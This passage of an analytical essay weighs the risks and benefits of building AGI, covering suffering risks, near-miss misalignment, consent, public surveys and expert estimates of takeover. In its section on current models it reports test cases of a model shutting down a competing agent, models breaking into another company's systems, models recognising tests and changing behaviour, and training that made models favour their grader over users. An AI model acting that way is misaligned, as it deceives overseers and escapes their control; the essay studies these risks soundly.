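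No direct evidence supports the 10% figure for flourishing, which partly reflects the choice of benchmark. The benchmark is the best feasible future, defined as one better than 99.99% of the ways MacAskill thinks things could go. If he came to believe that a few very unlikely futures were vastly better than he had thought, his estimate of flourishing would fall even though the future he expects had not changed. Someone who thinks a society free of poverty, disease and oppression is nearly as good as possible would give a much higher figure.

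Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that the worlds where preventing a catastrophe changes the outcome are probably worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the expected flourishing of the future they saved is only 1.9%. By the same reasoning, the value of reducing p depends on the value of aligned AGI (V_A) in the worlds where alignment work changes the result, not on its average over all worlds. This matters much less if the risk of misalignment comes mainly from the technical difficulty of alignment, since the risk would then be high in well-run worlds too.

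By MacAskill's estimates, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival. If spending $10 billion on safety would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, spending it on the quality of the future would do as much good if it raised flourishing from 10% to 10.0125%. Nobody knows how to tell whether any programme would achieve even such a small increase. MacAskill suggests preventing concentration of power, giving AI good and reflective values as well as obedience, and making better decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

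MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that progress on flourishing is hard to make, and he claims only that this work has roughly the same priority as work on survival. A single company can pay for alignment research, but rules for space or rights for AIs would need laws and often treaties. Some of these would go against the interests of the people who must agree to them. The work might also take years to have an effect, and Forethought says it looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

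If flourishing is 10%, V_A is only 10 measured against the best feasible future, so with V_M at 0 a five-point cut in p is worth 0.5 units instead of 5. On the impersonal view, the loss from delay shrinks by the same factor, so the acceptable length of a delay stays the same. But the lower flourishing does change how alignment compares with attempts to improve the aligned future. The two also make each other more valuable, because if flourishing doubled, so would the benefit of each catastrophe prevented. The argument matters much less for someone who counts only people now alive, because a future at 10% of its potential could still give them very long and happy lives.

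All of this assumes that flourishing has positive value. If its value were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, and some writers on suffering take that possibility seriously.

### Aligned AGI and suffering

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if most lives weren't bad, because if the future contains enough minds, a small fraction of them could suffer more in total than every creature that has ever lived.

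An aligned AGI could still cause suffering. If it cared only about humans, it might build huge numbers of digital workers and be indifferent to their pain. Pain may have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, so workers that suffer might do some jobs better. The AGI might also run detailed simulations of minds or evolution for research that contain conscious beings. And if developers told it to give every living person a galaxy with no rules, some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. The usual precedent is industrial farming, where better technology has made it possible to raise animals in terrible conditions. Humans slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

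Barnett predicts that people would mostly use aligned AGI for themselves, and says this could cause vast suffering among other beings, so alignment might do more harm than good. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) warns that aligning AI with society's present values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent.

Sotala and Gloor discuss several replies. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, and one writer they cite describes people as "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in bad conditions because it is cheap. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, most of that suffering could end without anyone becoming kinder, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. This is encouraging, but the outcome would depend on cost, and the argument would fail if suffering workers really were more productive.

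Those who care about suffering could also pay to prevent it. If workers that feel no pain cost 1% more, people who owned a few per cent of the world's resources could cover the difference for everyone. But the same willingness to pay makes threats profitable. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI in conflict with someone who cares about suffering might create suffering minds to extort them.

On most views, happiness counts too. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that some civilisations might devote resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, and others to producing as much suffering as possible. If both take the same resources to produce, even a weak bias towards kindness would leave more happiness than suffering. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, but expects people to miss chances to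 create good things more often than they create bad ones. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

The value of alignment work depends mainly on whether aligned or misaligned AGI would cause more suffering. The table shows V_A − V_M for different amounts of suffering and different weights on it, assuming the aligned future contains 100 units of happiness and the misaligned one contains 5.

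| Units of suffering | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned 5, misaligned 2 | 92 | 65 | −205 |
| Aligned 1, misaligned 2 | 96 | 105 | 195 |

In the top row, alignment becomes harmful only if suffering has more than about 32 times the weight of happiness. If the weight is between 20 and 32, the aligned future is bad overall but the misaligned one is worse. Someone with such values should prefer that nobody build AGI, but should still support alignment if AGI will be built anyway. In the bottom row, the more weight suffering has, the more valuable alignment becomes. Sotala and Gloor expect outcomes closer to this row. They recommend general alignment work because suffering on this scale would go against most people's values, and an aligned AGI could prevent it.

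### Near-misses

A failed attempt at alignment might also be worse than no attempt. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, compares an AI that fills the universe with paperclips to one that gets human values almost right. The paperclip maker has little reason to create minds like ours, while the other AI might create enormous numbers of them and get something important wrong.

His simplest example is an AI with a perfect description of human values and a mistaken minus sign, so that it pursues the worst possible outcome. He also mentions a real case in which a small error reversed a message. In 2016, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received a phishing email, and an aide who meant to call it illegitimate typed "legitimate" instead, which led to the chairman's account being hacked. In a somewhat more realistic example, humans ask for as many happy minds as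 possible, and the AI misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might also give too much weight to historical values. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams.

Near-misses are a kind of misalignment, so they lower V_M and make full alignment more valuable. If ordinary failures are worth 0, near-misses are worth −200, and a tenth of failures are near-misses, V_M is −20. Cutting p by five percentage points is then worth 6 units instead of 5, as long as both kinds of failure become rarer in proportion. But alignment work might turn some ordinary failures into near-misses. If three percentage points of ordinary failure became successes and two became near-misses, the net loss would be 1 unit. Later work that turned five percentage points of near-misses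 into successes would gain 15 units.

Tomasik therefore expects near-miss risk to rise and then fall as humanity does more alignment research. With no research, AI would not be aimed at human values and so could not narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it would not miss. He doesn't say whether more research would now raise or lower the risk. One LessWrong reader of Davidson's note assumed that an AI whose alignment had only just failed would be better than average because it would keep some human values, but whether it would be better depends on which values it lost.

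Tomasik himself doubts that near-misses cause more suffering overall than other failures. An AI that roughly understood human values might avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip-making AI would simulate them if that were useful. He also notes that for people who value happiness, alignment has a large benefit to weigh against the risk.

Tomasik's argument is more troubling for attempts to write a concern for suffering directly into an AI's goals. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering, such a concern could prevent at most that millionth, but it would produce the whole amount if its sign were reversed and the AI maximized suffering instead. By this calculation, which he calls simplistic, a chance of reversal above one in a million would make the attempt harmful in expectation.

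Tomasik thinks research aimed at avoiding near-misses could help, as do Sotala and Gloor. Yudkowsky proposes never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out what people would consider worse than death. Another proposal is to give the AI a simple fallback goal in case its main one fails a safety check. Sotala and Gloor warn against making that fallback goal the reduction of suffering, because rival AIs could then threaten to create suffering to control the AI.

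## The view that good expected outcomes do not license the gamble

An expected-value calculation gives the same total no matter who decides or whether they consult anyone else. In practice, a few company heads and officials would probably decide, and most of the 8 billion people who might die would have no say. Some critics think this makes the gamble wrong even if its expected value is high.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in the back of a taxi. The bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver, because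 Altman doesn't know the probability of catastrophe, far more is at stake, and he hasn't asked the people he would put at risk.

The taxi case doesn't show that consent matters, because the jump is a terrible bet whether or not the passenger agrees to it. It saves five minutes, but for someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of about five months of life. A better test would be a passenger who is having a heart attack and is more likely to survive if the taxi jumps the bridge. Most people would probably still want the driver to ask first. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient raises the same issue, since a surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without permission does wrong even if the odds are good.

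Häggström would accept some risk. He borrows from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson the idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no number, but says his is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying the number to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, extinction would be more likely than not.

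He finds one precedent for a choice like this. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody outside a secret project had any say in the decision.

### Why a majority and not everyone

Doctors need the informed consent of each patient. Häggström considers extending this rule to everyone AGI might kill, but a veto for every person would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people and stop technological progress. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people who object can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take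 elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because success would also transform work and the rest of society.

In his later essay on Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom does not address consent in his paper on timing. An American election would not be enough, since the United States has only about 4% of the world's people.

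This is a reasonable political standard, but it is weaker than the taxi case suggests. The family in the taxi could refuse the risk, but if 60% of the world voted to go ahead, the other 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. Anyone who believes that each person has a right not to be endangered still has to explain when a majority may override that right.

### Rights and reasonable objections

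Robert Nozick, who based his political philosophy on individual rights, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of killing people still violates their rights. If any chance does, nobody may drive a car. He considered a threshold that gets lower as the harm gets worse, but we can't work out where to put it from the idea of a right alone. An individual's right also doesn't become stronger when everyone faces the danger together, since each person still has only one life to lose.

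In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses everyday risks to argue that people who believe in such rights would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy. People who drive to work may run someone over, and people who chat with a friend may pass on the flu. Governments also impose risks when they raise a speed limit without asking each person who might die as a result. Decker is right that the danger to others can't settle the matter by itself.

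Hansson offers a way to distinguish these cases in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads. AGI might qualify if its benefits reached everyone, but at present a few companies choose the risk, and the people exposed to it have no enforceable claim to a share of the benefits.

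In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the contractualist T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects to a principle on their own behalf, so small benefits to a million people can't add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge an act by people's prospects in advance or by what actually happens to them, and the two approaches can give opposite answers about AGI.

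Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and launching AGI would kill one person in five, with no way of knowing whom, and give everyone else 20 more years. Before the launch, each person can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 years instead of 40, so nobody has grounds to object. Afterwards, 1.6 billion people have died, each losing 40 years so that others could gain 20. Because each victim loses more than any survivor gains, a victim's objection to launching is stronger than any survivor's objection to not launching.

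Whether a contractualist would oppose the launch depends on the size of the benefit. If each survivor gained 1,360 years of life, as in Bostrom's main case, the largest individual loss would come from not launching. A contractualist could then oppose the launch only by giving extra weight to the worst-off or to deaths that someone causes.

It also matters whether people die separately or together. If the one-in-five risk is that everyone dies, each person still has an expected 48 years, but the objection that some people die for the benefit of survivors no longer applies. This form of contractualism therefore suggests that a gamble with extinction is better than a policy that kills a fifth of humanity for certain, though many people find it worse.

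Judging by prospects doesn't always favour launching either, because people differ in how many years they have left. At a 30% risk, someone with 40 years left can expect 42 with AGI. Someone with 70 years left can expect only 63, and so has an objection to launching. But someone with 10 years left can expect 21, and could object to waiting. That person would lose more by waiting (11 years) than the person with 70 years left would lose by launching (7 years), so even this version of contractualism may not justify refusing to launch.

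### Consequentialist replies

Consequentialists point out that delay also leads to deaths among people who never agreed to it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year spent organising a worldwide vote. The usual answer is that people need consent for what they do to others, but not for what they fail to do. Consequentialists reject that distinction, and it also creates a problem for supporters of a ban, since a ban actively stops people who would gladly take the risk. However, a dying patient who tries an experimental drug endangers nobody else, while a company that launches AGI imposes the risk on everyone, which seems a good reason to give more weight to those who refuse.

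The calculation can also include consent. People dislike having others gamble with their lives, and a launch against their wishes might destroy trust in governments and companies. In the example where aligned AGI is worth 100, misaligned AGI 0 and no AGI 10, suppose that launching without consent lowers the value of either outcome by 20. The break-even risk of misalignment then falls from 90% to 70%. Consent matters a lot here, but a large enough benefit still outweighs it, and people who believe in rights against risk would say this misses the point.

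A consequentialist might still support a firm rule that developers must get consent. The people who decide when to launch stand to gain money and fame, and may be unusually willing to take risks, so they are likely to overestimate how good the gamble is for everyone else. A rule they can't set aside whenever they expect a good outcome might produce better results than leaving the decision to their own calculations.

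### What risk the public would accept

Developers have made little effort to find out what people would agree to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one AI company it assessed had asked the public what level of risk is acceptable, and scored the company 0% on that point.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the most relevant survey, which covered 933 people in Australia. Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, someone with 40 years left could expect about 59 more years by accepting, and the break-even risk would be 33%. This result gives some support to Häggström's guess that an average person would refuse such a risk even for the chance to live to 1,000, although the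 survey offered a smaller benefit and only half refused.

In the same survey, 80% would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that cut would save an expected 360 million of the people now alive. About 620 million people die in ten years, so counting only people now alive, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented if AGI could have prevented more than 58% of those deaths. Noetel's summary of the question doesn't mention deaths during the delay. It also leaves "catastrophic" undefined and paraphrases the questions, so the answers are better evidence of strong caution than of an exact limit.

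Noetel adds that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says kills about 150 people a year. Applied literally to extinction, that standard would allow a risk of about 1 in 53 million a year. Few respondents can have meant this, and people can easily ask for a very high standard when the question mentions no trade-offs.

People are more divided in polls that mention benefits. In September 2026 the firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for Politico. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could choose to pause AI development, on the grounds that AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce risks, or to continue it to get "significant benefits". IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45.1% to 50.8% chose a pause, depending on the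 country, and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the United States 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% were undecided.

Neither pausing nor continuing has a solid majority in any of the six countries, so the verdict depends on which one needs it. Häggström puts the burden on those who want to build, and by that standard they don't have consent. If pausing needed a solid majority, it would fall short too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, a view people can't express when the only choices are pausing and continuing.

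These six countries also contain only a small share of the world's population. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults felt positive about AI than felt negative. Liking AI is very different from accepting a risk of death, but a worldwide vote might be more favourable to AGI than a Western one.

### Whether extinction seems worse than the deaths it involves

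Contractualism has trouble explaining why extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because people who never exist can't object. Most people don't seem to find extinction much worse either, at least at first. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

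The table shows the share who chose the second difference, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad".

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
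| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future unless something prompts them to consider it. The last group had only 71 members, recruited through effective altruist channels, but the gap between them and everyone else is very large.

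The plain question is a demanding test of whether people give extinction extra weight, because the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. Someone could think the end of humanity is as bad as another 4 billion deaths, about half the world's population, and still choose the first difference, since 80% is more than 20% plus 50%. The 77% of British respondents who chose it may therefore give extinction considerable extra weight, up to the equivalent of about 4.8 billion deaths. The utopia version is arguably the most relevant to AGI, because AGI's supporters promise something similar. In that version, most people thought the loss of the future was worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

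More recent work suggests that these answers may not be settled opinions. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

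They also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some of them the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how people prioritised extinction against other issues. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but didn't change their priorities either.

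A worldwide vote on AGI could be just as sensitive to what voters read beforehand. That would make it hard to meet Häggström's condition that voters be well informed, because someone would have to decide whether the ballot paper mentions the 170,000 deaths a day, the generations who might never be born, or both.

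## How likely is misalignment, and how large are the benefits?

Experts' published probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from about 5% to 75%, partly because they describe different events over different periods. Public estimates of the benefits vary less, mainly because few people have tried to check them.

### What the probabilities measure

The 5% and 10% that Jones uses come from the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people in autumn 2023, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent saw the last question in the table and at most one of the first three.

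| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control the AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| If machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

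The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. The last event is arguably the broadest, but its mean estimate was the lowest. That question had respondents divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have made them think harder about the good ones. Whatever the reason, a change of wording can double the mean estimate.

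The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The mean is the better input for an expected-value calculation, at least for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the median doesn't depend on how high those numbers are. The median would be 5% whether the most worried tenth of respondents said 25% or 95%.

The second of these figures is the closest to p, the probability that AGI is misaligned, but none matches it exactly. The first and third also cover misuse and war, and all of them leave out misaligned AGI that does less damage.

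About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The median estimate has hardly changed despite years of rapid progress. An earlier survey described in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, with 20% for an extremely good one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a much higher figure of one in three, but that includes "bad" outcomes as well as extremely bad ones. Estimates also vary with who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% on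 nearly the same question that researchers had answered with 16.2%.

Other estimates come from one person or a small group. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the danger into six premises, from whether powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 to whether they permanently disempower humanity in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability given the earlier ones, then multiplies them. The result was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable" and raised to more than 10% a year later. Small changes in the premises have a large effect on the total. Six premises at 60% each give 5%, and six at 80% give 26%. Carlsmith's total also includes the chance that nobody builds such systems, whereas the break-even formula uses the probability of catastrophe given that someone does. If the chance that nobody builds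 them were one half, a total of 5% would mean 10% in the formula.

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and applies only to a transition at full speed. It is the chance of irreversibly losing control during the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 7% a month. Gan describes the figure as a worked example based on the group's judgment.

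Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, told an audience in Toronto on 9 November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody can stop them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he has no mathematical model, regards any number as a subjective opinion, and would call the risk a coin flip only if the industry took the fastest possible path, which he doesn't expect.

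In September he put the risk of AI takeover at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November his estimate for the next year was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had seen two more months of AI progress, but an estimate that more than doubles in that time is rough.

These estimates differ partly because they assume different conditions. For a full-speed transition, the AI Futures Project puts the risk at 75% and Christiano puts it at about 50%. Someone who accepts 75% for that case, gives it a 30% chance of happening, and puts the risk at 10% otherwise would estimate an overall risk of 29.5%. But a real disagreement remains, since Christiano's September estimate for three years was already as high as the average researcher's for a century.

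### Why nobody can check them

People can't test estimates of the chance of misalignment the way they test a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days given a 10% chance. AGI will arrive only once, and if it causes human extinction, nobody will be able to check the forecasts afterward. No earlier event resembles it closely enough to estimate a frequency from.

Each year without an AI takeover is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who puts the yearly risk of takeover at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% both expect next year to be safe. Seven safe years would favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.

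The same researchers seem to have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would progress. In 2023, their combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, according to Infobae, Christiano said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. This doesn't show that the researchers' risk estimates are too low, but many of them presumably expected decades of safety research before AI became this capable, and a shorter period would seem to increase the danger.

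Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two self-described sceptics of technological apocalypse, objects to putting a probability on AI catastrophe. It argues that such numbers look precise but depend on speculative chains of events, and that every well-known incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker than it sounds, because a failed test flight still reveals something about the design, and in one of these tests the models broke into another company's systems. Even without estimating the risk, a government that lets development continue is acting as if the risk were below its break-even level.

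### What current models show

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's newest models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain lesser forms of misalignment. The company nonetheless raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to behaviour in tests, including one in which the model Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

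METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to their training or the safeguards. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

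For AGI, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to take control, so the risk is 0.2%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 50% chance of being able to take control, the risk rises to 10%.

Capabilities are also growing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. In its *Review of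 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again called the catastrophic risk from the July models low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A finding of low risk that depends on limited capabilities could therefore be out of date within months.

Experiments on training give more direct evidence about goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader's preferences differed from those of its users or developers, then observed whose preferences it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. This shows that training for high scores can make a model more inclined to pursue them, which is the mechanism Greenblatt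 and Christiano worry about. But the run included no safety training, and following a grader's preference over a user's is far less extreme than seizing power to control the grading. The experiment makes this route to misalignment more credible, but it doesn't measure how often AGI would become misaligned this way.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 7%. If a misaligned model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability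 only to 19%.

These studies are still useful if AI improves without sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on that assumption because it lets developers test their methods on each generation of models before the next. They accept that the assumption covers only the next few steps, and that AI becomes harder for people to supervise the further its abilities exceed theirs. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change with scale among the limits of its own assessment.

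### How large the benefits are, and how soon they come

The models in earlier sections assume enormous gains from aligned AGI. For people to live Bostrom's 1,400 years, medicine would have to prevent 97% of the deaths in his model. Preventing 90% would give 400 years, and preventing half, as Jones assumes, would give 80.

Medical results from 2026 are encouraging but much smaller. In September, Insilico Medicine began dosing patients in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four more years if things go well. In October, Microsoft published a study of simulated cases. Its AI correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard ones, and general physicians using reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.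 Neither result is evidence about ageing, and better diagnosis saves lives only where a treatment exists and hospitals adopt the system.

AGI might design better drugs in a week, but doctors would still need years to find out whether a treatment for ageing keeps people alive. The table shows how such a delay changes the break-even risk for people now alive, compared with never building AGI. It assumes that people die at Bostrom's figure for the present death rate until the treatments arrive.

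| Years from launch to treatment | 1,400 years, no discounting | 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 80 years, no discounting | 80 years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 96% | 31% | 44% | 15% |
| 20 | 95% | 21% | 38% | 9% |

If treatment gives people 1,400 years of life and future years count as much as present ones, a slow rollout hardly matters. For people who discount the future, a 20-year wait cuts the break-even risk by at least half. Dying patients might accept treatments before the trials finish, which would shorten the wait for those with the most to gain.

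October's advances in mathematics show how fast progress can be when research doesn't have to wait for results from patients. A computer can check a proof soon after a model writes it. Most economic growth depends on factories, building sites and regulators, so mathematics is probably closer to an upper limit on how fast the benefits can arrive than to a typical case.

Christiano cites some direct evidence on paid work from a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share of AI's results that were acceptable rose in a year from under 2% to around 40%. To compare this with the growth in the economists' models, suppose that an economy needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, AI does a share s of it for free, and the people it replaces move to the remaining work. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If AI did 40% of all work, output would rise by two-thirds,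 once. For the economy to grow 10% a year instead of 2% for 20 years, AI would have to do 78% of all work, including physical work. For Growiec and Prettner's 30% growth over the same period, it would have to do over 99%. This calculation is crude because it leaves out new inventions, but it suggests that 10% growth needs something close to full AGI and many robots.

AI researchers expect a delay too. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Someone with 40 years left to live could therefore spend most of them waiting for the speed-up.

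Rentosertib and Microsoft's system also came from AI short of AGI, so they raise the value of the future without AGI (V_0) as well as the value with it. If such AI eventually halved the death rate without AGI, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 28%. A pause would also sacrifice fewer benefits, because people could keep using existing models. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year and the value of AI services grows with its square root, so their value to customers would double in a year even if nobody improved the models.

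### Why the largest benefits come with the largest risk

In most of the calculations so far, the probability of misalignment and the value of aligned AGI are chosen separately, although both depend on how capable the AI is. Carlsmith's list of abilities that would give AI power over people includes scientific research and engineering, which would also cure diseases and raise growth. In Gan's model, an increase in a single capability index raises both the quality of the services customers receive and the danger of losing control. Shah and colleagues note that if AI automates research, progress speeds up and people have less time to notice and correct problems.

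October's mathematical results make both the benefits and the danger more credible. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano calls them "an extremely alarming warning shot" because similar gains in machine learning would let AI improve itself much faster.

This connection lowers the expected value of going ahead. With V_M at 0, that value is the average of (1 − p) × V_A over the different ways AGI might turn out, and it equals

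(1 − average p) × (average V_A) − Cov(p, V_A).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when high risk and high value tend to occur together. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be modest, with a value of 40 and a 5% risk, or very powerful, with a value of 160 and a 45% risk. The average value is 100 and the average risk is 25%, so using the averages gives an expected value of 75. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives the correct figure, 63. If waiting were worth 70, someone who used the averages would build AGI when they should wait.

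Safety work becomes more valuable for the same reason. In this example, a measure that removes a quarter of the risk in both cases is worth 9.25 units, compared with 6.25 if one uses the averages, because most of the risk it removes is in the case where success is worth the most. Forethought's argument about badly run worlds would instead lower the value of safety work, because it implies that risk is highest where success is worth least. Both effects could be real.

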